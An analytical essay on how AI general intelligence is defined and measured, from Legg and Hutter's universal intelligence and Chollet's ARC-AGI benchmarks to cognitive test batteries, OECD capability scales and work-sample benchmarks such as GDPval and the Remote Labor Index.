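The agent, π, is a rule that picks the next action based on everything it has seen so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count most and the total over infinitely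 many environments stays finite. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum (Σ) of these weighted rewards over all environments that a computer could simulate.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while agent B scores 0.5 and 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
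| First environment 2 bits, second 5 bits | 1 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/32 = 0.250 | 0.5 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/32 = 0.156 |
| First environment 5 bits, second 2 bits | 1 × 1/32 + 0 × 1/4 = 0.031 | 0.5 × 1/32 + 1 × 1/4 = 0.266 |

Agent A wins in the first row. If the two complexities are swapped, B wins easily, although neither agent has changed.

Such a swap can happen because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. Chess is less complex in a language that has a built-in command for setting up a chessboard. Defenders of the definition can point out that an environment's complexity can differ between two general-purpose languages by only a limited number of bits, because either language can imitate the other through an interpreter of fixed length. But this limit still allows large differences in the weights. Three bits were enough to reverse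 the ranking above, and an interpreter of 100 bits would allow weights to differ by a factor of about 10^30.

In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that any agent a computer can run will score as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine, and close to the minimum on another. Nobody has found a definition of a "natural" reference machine, one without odd built-in commands, that settles which machine to use. The definition of intelligence therefore still requires a choice of tasks, made by choosing the machine's language.

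Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Joel Veness built an approximation in 2011. They generated environments from random programs in a very small programming language, where short programs come up more often, so simple environments get more weight. They tested several learning algorithms in these environments, and the more sophisticated ones generally scored higher, as they had hoped. However, the environments were tiny, and a different language could produce a different ranking.

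In 2011, another group, which included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gave a test of this kind to both 20 people and Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm. The test used small abstract environments of a few connected cells. The algorithm did about as well as the people. As with Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program, the result is better evidence that the test doesn't measure intelligence well than that the algorithm is intelligent.

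### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet drew the opposite conclusion about scope. He thought that no intelligence is universal, and that a comparison with people should be limited to tasks people can learn. He also objected to measuring skill alone, because a developer can buy skill with training data. Leaving out some weights, his definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

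If two programs reach the same strength at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided it didn't start with more relevant knowledge. Chollet also defined these quantities in terms of program length, so his formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's. His practical substitute was a test that keeps relevant knowledge and practice to a minimum for everyone, so that differences in skill should reflect differences in how efficiently they learn.

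That test is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to keep only the largest shape. Every task has a different rule, and the rules use only ideas that children acquire by about age four, such as objects and simple counting.

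*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) cites two people's scores, 97% and 98%, as the human evidence for the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The makers tested the harder ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, on more than 400 untrained participants. Between two and ten people tried each task, and the makers kept only tasks that at least two had solved. They describe the tasks as 100% solvable by humans. That is true, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, because a task could qualify even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed.

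AI systems improved slowly on ARC-AGI-1 at first. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. Scores then rose quickly once models began to reason at length before answering. By early 2026 a cheap commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 84.7% on the benchmark at 17 cents per task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

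Some of this progress may have come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a Gemini model that referred to the numbers in a grid by the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on many similar tasks. Keeping test items private doesn't prevent this, because a model can practise the type of task without seeing the items themselves. Under Chollet's definition, such practice counts as experience and should lower the result, but the test score doesn't account for it.

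Very small networks also do surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. One with 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical commercial model, scored 45%. Another, with 76,000 parameters, trained only on the puzzle it was solving and scored 20%. Neither can do anything else, so a good score doesn't show general ability. Yet the second network is rather impressive by Chollet's definition, because it started with almost no knowledge and had almost no practice. ARC-AGI mainly tests efficiency on one family of tasks, which is a different property from generality across many.

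### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and acts with a few keys or by clicking. Without being told the rules or the goal, the player has to explore, work out how to win, and then do it over several levels of increasing difficulty. The designers avoided letters, numbers and resemblances to existing games.

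ARC Prize recorded 486 people making 2,893 attempts at candidate games for its benchmark. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them completed every level. The final set has 135 games, 110 of them private.

For each level that an AI system completes, its score is

(human baseline / number of actions the system used)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The score for a level can slightly exceed 100%, but the total cannot. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, so on a hard level the AI system is compared only with players who were good enough to finish it.

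At release the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The squaring penalizes slow success so heavily that a system that completed every level, but took five times as many actions as a human, would score only 4%. A score of 0.50% therefore doesn't mean that the model solved one game in 200.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same semi-private set of 55 games with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard harness passes on only the notes that a model writes down between moves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting,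 well above its best result with the standard one.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, saying that turning on these two features tripled its scores. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that it uses the same settings for all providers to keep the comparison fair. It now publishes both results. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. For a comparison with people, the higher figure may be more appropriate, because people remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

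The human comparison reported by ARC Prize uses the second harness. On average, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even once machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong.

Whether Astra is more efficient than people overall depends on what one counts. ARC Prize counts actions and leaves out computing, money and thinking time. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human participants received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. ARC Prize's count also leaves out training, which is a larger omission. Chollet's formula requires the amount of practice on similar games that went into Astra, and outsiders can't tell what that was. The people had practised too, on years of other games and puzzles, but probably far less than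 a model could have.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test only a narrow sample of human skills. Unlike most work, they have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

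This is consistent with ARC Prize's warning at the launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so each version collects tasks that people can do and current systems can't. A low score is therefore good evidence that a system lacks something people have, but a high score shows only that this particular gap has closed, and the makers then look for another. ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation in the next version. A human baseline for that will be harder to collect, because members of the public can't be expected to innovate in a 90-minute session.

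## Test batteries modelled on human cognition

ARC-AGI tests how efficiently a system solves one family of puzzles. Four groups have proposed something closer to the Wechsler scale, with a list of abilities and a result for each. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) grade AI systems against fixed pass marks. Google DeepMind wants to rank them against a sample of adults, and the OECD asks experts to rate them. A group led by the AI researcher Lexin Zhou rates the test questions and infers a system's abilities from which ones it gets right.

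### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten abilities worth up to ten points each and graded two OpenAI models. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Their website still listed only these two scores in August 2026.

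The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated things, are at the bottom. Psychologists built the theory over about a century by applying factor analysis to many collections of test scores. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it.

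| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe how people board an airliner | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
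| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid made-up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a shape after rotating it mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

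Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower skills. For common sense, worth two points, a system must exceed 85% on a benchmark of everyday physical knowledge and 80% on another of moral judgement. To earn both points for science, it needs top grades in two of physics, chemistry and biology in the US Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take for university credit. A system that failed biology could therefore still get full marks for science.

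These pass marks are the only comparison with people. A top grade in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better, but only among students who chose to take that exam. Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the whole set of tasks to a sample of well-educated adults. They explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a degree requires. A historian who has forgotten calculus would lose two points for that alone. Without human scores, nobody knows whether a typical graduate would score 95% or 75%, compared with GPT-5's 57%.

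The reliability of the scores is also unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and won't mistake success on one dataset for the ability itself. This gives some protection against contamination, especially as they recommend rewording questions. But two people could give the same system different scores. A publisher of human tests would measure how often graders agree, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

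Validating the ten abilities in people doesn't show whether they are separate in machines. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from differences among people, and Ilić and Gignac's statistical model with four of its abilities did not work for 591 language models. The theory is disputed for people too. In 2019 the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued that scores on the broad abilities often add little to a person's general score. The ten headings may still be a useful checklist, because a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real limitation however its abilities group together statistically.

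Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that the AGI score does not directly predict automation. They note that products such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent. Because the score leaves out specialist knowledge and physical skills, it isn't the missing test of working skills, even if its tasks turn out to be valid.

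### The same profile can score 57% or zero

Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing long-term memories. It earns nine points toward AGI for its speed, although it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

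Whether strengths can offset weaknesses affects the result far more than the exact weights do. If the three abilities closest to schooling (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%. If working memory and the two long-term memory abilities counted double instead, it would score 50%. Both scores are within ten points of the published total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed averaging the same profiles in ways that penalise imbalance. He used a family of averages called generalised means:

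average = (mean of each score^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. The table applies these rules to GPT-5's published profile and to the same profile with long-term storage raised from 0% to 30%, a change Fourati also considers.

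| Rule | GPT-5 | With 30% on long-term storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

How close GPT-5 appears to AGI depends on how the same test results are averaged. It is more than halfway there by the ordinary average but at zero by the geometric mean. A modest improvement in long-term storage would barely change the first score but would raise the second past halfway.

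Fourati summarises a profile by averaging over all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. To avoid multiplying by zero, he replaces a score of zero with 0.0001%. With this floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% instead of zero. With a floor of 1%, it would be about 39%, and the summary score would be about 36%. Graders who award whole points can't tell 0.0001% from 1%, so the tests give no reason to prefer either floor.

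Fourati argues for penalising imbalance because abilities depend on one another. Working memory limits how well people reason, for example, and a complex machine can be only as good as its weakest part. The argument is good for long-term storage, which many tasks need, but much weaker for some other abilities, such as hearing. A deaf adult who scored zero on hearing and full marks on the other nine abilities would get 90% from the ordinary average, zero from the geometric mean and a little under 40% from Fourati's summary score. Few people would accept either of the last two scores as a measure of that adult's general intelligence.

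Fourati also argues that his score of 24% for GPT-5 is closer than the ordinary average to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. But percentages from different tests have no common unit, and a low summary score will always be close to the result on some hard benchmark.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates two questions that people in this dispute tend to conflate. Commensurability concerns whether a gain on one part of a test means as much as an equal gain on another, and compensability concerns whether one may make up for the other. The AGI score has trouble with both. It gives one point for drawing circles quickly with a mouse and one for understanding a long document. Even if the two were equally hard to achieve, a firm that needs someone to read contracts would not accept skill at drawing circles as a substitute.

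*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the AGI score with one advantage over a company's own definition. Psychologists developed the underlying theory for other purposes, so Hendrycks and colleagues can't revise it when a system gets close to the threshold. But they did choose how to adapt the tests, weight each ability and combine the results, and the same system can score 57% or zero depending on those choices.

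### Workarounds

A system can also do well on a task without the ability the task is meant to test. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of a strength to cover for a weakness a "capability contortion". Their main example is the context window, the text a model can take in at once. A programmer may paste an entire codebase into it for every request because the model can't remember the code from the day before. This takes a lot of computation, and in their view it breaks down on work that builds up over days or weeks. Another example is a model that uses a search tool to look up facts it can't reliably recall.

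They argue that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They would prefer a component that stores experience by continually adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training. But their own tasks don't always require one. An assistant that saves every conversation and can search the records could correctly tell a user what they talked about yesterday without changing any weights. The evaluator then has to decide whether the records are part of the system or an outside aid.

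Some of their tasks come closer to distinguishing between the two. In one, the system must remember a user's corrections and apply them later without a reminder. A searchable record isn't enough for this, because the system must also realise that there is something to look for. For example, an accountant may tell an AI assistant in March to book a client's software subscriptions differently. When a new invoice arrives in June, the assistant has to book it correctly even though nobody mentions the March instruction. If it does so every time, the accountant has little reason to care whether it used a record or new weights.

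Burnell and colleagues would assess the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside and a result for the model alone would not represent what customers use. They concede that this makes intelligence depend partly on the harness (the software around the model), as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also concede that a system that searches the internet during a history test is showing how well it searches, not what it remembers. At a minimum, they require that people in the comparison have the same tools, which makes it fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

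### A design for comparing systems with adults

The DeepMind framework is more careful than the AGI score about comparison with humans, but it has no results yet for real systems. Burnell and colleagues drew on mental tests, experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients to identify eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

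The DeepMind list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the differences would change a system's score. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed, but do not count it as a faculty because it also depends on hardware and network connections. Without speed, GPT-5's AGI score would rise from 57% to 60%. The DeepMind list also includes metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate heading for either, and test social understanding through items under knowledge, vision and reasoning.

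The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give a system many private tasks for each faculty, varying the format so that the results don't depend on a single one, such as multiple choice. They then compare its results with those of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they produce a profile that shows the system's percentile on each of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues also want error margins, because a badly worded prompt, a task that fails to isolate its faculty or randomness in the system's answers can shift a score.

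They deliberately give no total and instead describe what certain profiles would mean. A system below the human median on one or more faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would match the capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample", and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

The 50% figure is true of each faculty separately but misleading for all ten together. If people's scores on any two faculties correlate at 0.5, about the average for human tests, and follow a joint normal distribution, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only 1/11 of people, or about 9%, on all ten. By symmetry, only 9% of people would score above the median on all ten. Higher correlations would raise both shares. Requiring a machine to pass every median is therefore stricter than requiring it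 to be as capable as a typical adult, since most typical adults would fail.

Machines also have abilities with no exact human counterpart. People read by sight, or by touch in braille, while a language model receives text directly as units of text. Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. This rule is workable for comprehension, but it doesn't cover tasks such as counting letters, which may be hard for a model because of how it receives text.

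The largest gap is between measuring the ten faculties and predicting how well a system will do actual work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complex social interactions. These hypotheses are reasonable, but Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to test them. They also say that a company deploying a system must test it on the work in question, whatever its cognitive profile. If the system fails, cognitive tests could help explain why.

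The framework also lacks many of the tests it would use. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a contest for new ones on Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in the five abilities where Google thought the gap in testing was widest, and four grand prizes of $25,000. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April, and Google planned to announce the winners on 1 June.

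A contest like this can produce clever tasks quickly. Entrants could try their tests on several leading models through the platform to see whether the tests distinguish between them. They would find it harder to show within a month that a new attention test measures attention, or to recruit a representative sample of adults to take it. Even an excellent entry would provide only material for the first two stages of the protocol.

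### Nine scales judged by experts

The OECD has ratings for real systems and was aiming at working skills from the start, but it relies much more on judgement. In June 2025 it published trial versions of nine AI Capability Indicators. Each is a scale from level 1, which stands for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, where AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD, the work took five years and involved more than 50 outside experts. The OECD rated the best systems of November 2024 as follows:

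| Scale | Level | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Broad knowledge and many languages, but made-up facts and weak analytical reasoning |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good memory of past exchanges, limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Superhuman planning programs in narrow fields; language models too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | Surprising strategies from the game-playing program AlphaZero |
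| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with evaluating own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalises from stored knowledge, doesn't learn as it goes |
| Vision | 3 | Copes with modest changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms work in tightly controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps |

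No single system had this profile. The 3 for creativity was based on AlphaZero, a 2017 system that taught itself chess and similar games, while the experts put language models at 2. The planning programs that count toward problem solving can't hold a conversation. Hernández-Orallo's objection to crediting "AI" with tests that different systems passed therefore applies to the OECD's whole profile. The objection matters less to a factory willing to buy several machines than to someone who wants to know how close any one system is to general intelligence. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for general intelligence.

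The levels rank difficulty, with no fixed distance between them. Level 3 doesn't mean 60% of the way to human ability, and the same level on two scales doesn't mean equal progress. The clearest example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. The ability to evaluate one's knowledge critically appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale, but hallucination disappears only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, and critical thinking appears only at level 5 of the language scale. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and says it may need to harmonise the scales. It also attributes the clustering of ratings at 2 and 3 partly to how it built the scales, with past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top.

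The rule for awarding a level isn't entirely settled either. According to the chapter on methods, AI at a given level can robustly and reliably do everything described up to that level, but in the overview of ratings, doing most of it is enough. This difference could decide the language rating. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3, and rated them 3 because they met most of the description despite hallucinating and reasoning poorly. Under the stricter rule, the rating would be 2.

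To validate the scales, the OECD asked 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education to review them in late 2024. Some assessed the whole framework and others assessed scales in their own fields. Their reviews are evidence about the scales' content, but they don't show that two panels would give the same system the same level, or that systems at higher levels do better work. The OECD's earlier panels on adult numeracy disagreed widely about specific questions that they could read, so panels may not agree on a broad description of "problem solving" either.

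The ratings also predate much progress. The experts had seen only a preview of OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, and they thought it was still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. GPT-6 Astra's results on research mathematics make the comment about weak analytical reasoning seem dated, but they are little evidence of progress in manipulation or social perception. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 and monthly expert surveys from that year. In June 2026, its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page had a new measure of jobs but no mention of new ratings.

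The OECD's technical report includes a tenth scale, for consciousness, that was left out of the published set. *From PISA to AI*, also by the OECD, describes the indicators as a framework for developing a systematic battery of valid AI tests in the future, not as a finished test. It compares the planned battery to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds.

### From ratings to occupations

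The OECD has gone further than Hendrycks or DeepMind in connecting the abilities on its scales to jobs. In 2025 it outlined one possible method, in which job experts would judge what level on each scale a sample of occupations and tasks requires. AI tools and statistical methods would then extend these judgements to the tens of thousands of tasks in O\*NET and its European counterpart.

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, from 2026, summarises the differences between job requirements and AI's ratings in an "AI Capability Gap" index. For example, if a job needs level 3 in language and level 4 in social interaction, and AI is rated at levels 3 and 2, there is no gap in language and a gap of two levels in social interaction. The smaller an occupation's overall gap, the more exposed it is to AI. The gaps are smallest for administrative work and routine handling of information, and largest for jobs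 that depend on judgement in context, understanding people and taking responsibility.

The index is meant to inform analysis of the next five to ten years, and the OECD stresses that actual effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and how firms organise work. Press coverage was less cautious. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reported that the gap had "effectively closed" for office and administrative support workers, and named bookkeeping clerks among those at most immediate risk of displacement.

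A closed gap means less than this suggests, because a system at level 3 in language may still hallucinate. If bookkeeping needs level 3, such a system meets the requirement even if it sometimes invents an invoice number. An employer would dismiss a clerk who did that, but human clerks at the same level of language skill hardly ever do, so nobody listing the job's requirements would think to mention it. The mapping assumes that a level describes the same strengths and weaknesses in a person and a machine, which is the problem of measurement invariance again.

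But the index will understate how close newer systems are to jobs that need problem solving until its November 2024 ratings are updated. It could therefore overstate exposure for bookkeepers and understate it for analysts. The OECD could check for both errors by testing current systems on a sample of each occupation's work and seeing whether they do better where the gap is smaller.

### Rating what each question demands

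Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, started from the questions that systems answer. Their method addresses the complaint that a benchmark percentage doesn't show how hard the questions were. They wrote 18 scoring guides for rating what a question demands, from level 0 upwards. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, namely the length of the work and how unusual the question is.

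A question about whether a tenant can end a lease early might get level 3 for comprehension, 2 for logical reasoning, 3 for social science knowledge and 0 for spatial reasoning. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. They then measured how the success rate of each of 15 language models changed as questions demanded more of an ability. A model's score on that ability is roughly the level at which its chance of success falls to 50%. These scores form a profile of the model and, unlike a percentage, don't depend on how many easy questions a benchmark contains.

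The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark requires. One benchmark, based on civil service exams, is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its questions also demand specialist knowledge and metacognition. A model that reasons well may still fail them because it lacks the knowledge. Raters can identify these extra demands before any system takes the test, whereas Desai and colleagues needed the scores of 53 models to find that labels and results didn't match.

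The most useful part is a statistical model that the researchers trained to predict, from a question's 18 demand levels, whether a particular AI system would answer it correctly. Its predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. They were better than predictions based on the question's text, especially for tasks and benchmarks left out of training.

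The 88% figure should be compared with how often the systems succeed. If a system answers 75% of questions correctly, someone who predicts success every time will be right 75% of the time, so the method would add 13 percentage points. The advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks is better evidence, because a firm usually wants to know how a system will do on tasks that nobody has tried yet. Of the four proposals, only this one has had its predictions tested on AI systems.

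Those predictions, however, are about other benchmark questions, not paid work. The guides describe levels partly by how many people could meet them, but no representative sample of people took the questions, so a profile can't be converted into human percentiles. Using GPT-4o as the rater also adds some risk, because it may share blind spots with the models under test and underrate a demand that is easy for language models but hard for people.

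Good predictions also don't prove that the scales measure the abilities they are named after. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that a score can predict a limited outcome without measuring any single capability. For example, if the attention scale actually tracked question length, it would still help predict failure whenever longer questions are harder. Researchers could test this by adding distractions to a question while keeping its length and everything else the same, then checking whether success falls as the scale predicts.

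A firm that only wants the predictions could leave that question open. It could rate a few hundred of its own invoices, queries and reports using the same guides, let the system process them, and compare the results with the predictions. If the predictions are no more accurate than assuming the system will perform at its usual level, the 18 ratings are not worth making.

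## Tests made of paid work

A firm could test whether an AI system can process its invoices by giving it some of them, without relying on a theory of ability. OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, have each taken this approach and built a benchmark from tasks based on paid work. In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on OpenAI's benchmark and 6.3% on the Center's.

### Signs and samples

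Psychologists who study hiring have long debated whether to test abilities or the work itself. In 1968 Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished two kinds of evidence about an applicant, signs and samples. A score on a numeracy test is a sign, because the employer uses it to infer an ability and, from that, whether the applicant will keep good accounts. An hour of bookkeeping is a sample of the job. They thought employers relied too much on signs, and advised them to look for behaviour as close as possible to the job.

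Among people, work samples predict job performance about as well as ability tests do. Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) combined validation studies from two leading journals and found that ability tests were not superior to work samples. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reported correlations with job performance of 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for general cognitive ability. Sackett and colleagues (2022) revised these down to 0.33 and 0.31.

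The argument for work samples looks stronger for machines than for people. An employer can't ask applicants to work unpaid for a month, but can run an AI system on hundreds of old jobs. Nobody has to show that a score means the same thing in a person and a machine, because the graders judge only the finished work. If the tasks are a random sample of the work a firm cares about, the firm can use ordinary statistics to estimate how well the system would do on the rest, and would not need a battery of cognitive tests.

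An employer who watches an applicant keep accounts for an hour usually also assumes that she would notice a missing invoice, ask a colleague about it and remember the answer next week. The work sample is then partly a sign of other abilities, and it works because people who can keep accounts can generally do these other things too. With an AI system, the employer can count only on work that resembles the tasks in the test.

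### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if tasks that GPT-4o judged digital made up at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by ratings such as importance. They selected 44 occupations, including social workers, film editors and estate agents, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

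Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote in Excel from a price list and look up the relevant international standards. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and reviewers checked each at least three times. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, which take a professional a median of five hours. (The paper puts the average at about seven hours in one place and nine and a half in another.)

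To score a model, graders from the same occupation compared its work with the professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

When GDPval came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5 won or tied 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. The latest published figures seem to be those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cover other tests of professional work but not GDPval.

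These percentages are easy to misread, because work that loses to a professional's may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", where catastrophic meant something like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons and 29% of those losses were unfit for use, about 18% of all its work was unfit. Scored on the share of work fit for use, GPT-5 would have received 82% instead of 39%.

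Even so, around 3% of the losses were catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of all tasks. At that rate, a professional who spends seven hours on each task would have a catastrophic failure about every ten weeks.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The researchers mostly bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs, instead of having experts write tasks. The freelancers supplied the brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features.

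The final set has 240 projects, all but ten of them private. They took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633. Three graders compare an AI system's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether the system succeeded. It succeeds if its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the system succeeds.

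At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. These projects were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so Manus completed only 1.2% of the work by value. Across all agents, graders found that 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. In one kind of failure, a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

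The test conditions may have contributed to these results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first runs had a one-hour time limit and little of the relevant software installed. By July 2026, the organisers' improved harness gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

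The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July results as 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 464* (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The increase since launch reflects both better models and a better harness. With 240 projects, the margin of error puts Fable 5's score between roughly 12% and 21%. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could easily be due to chance.

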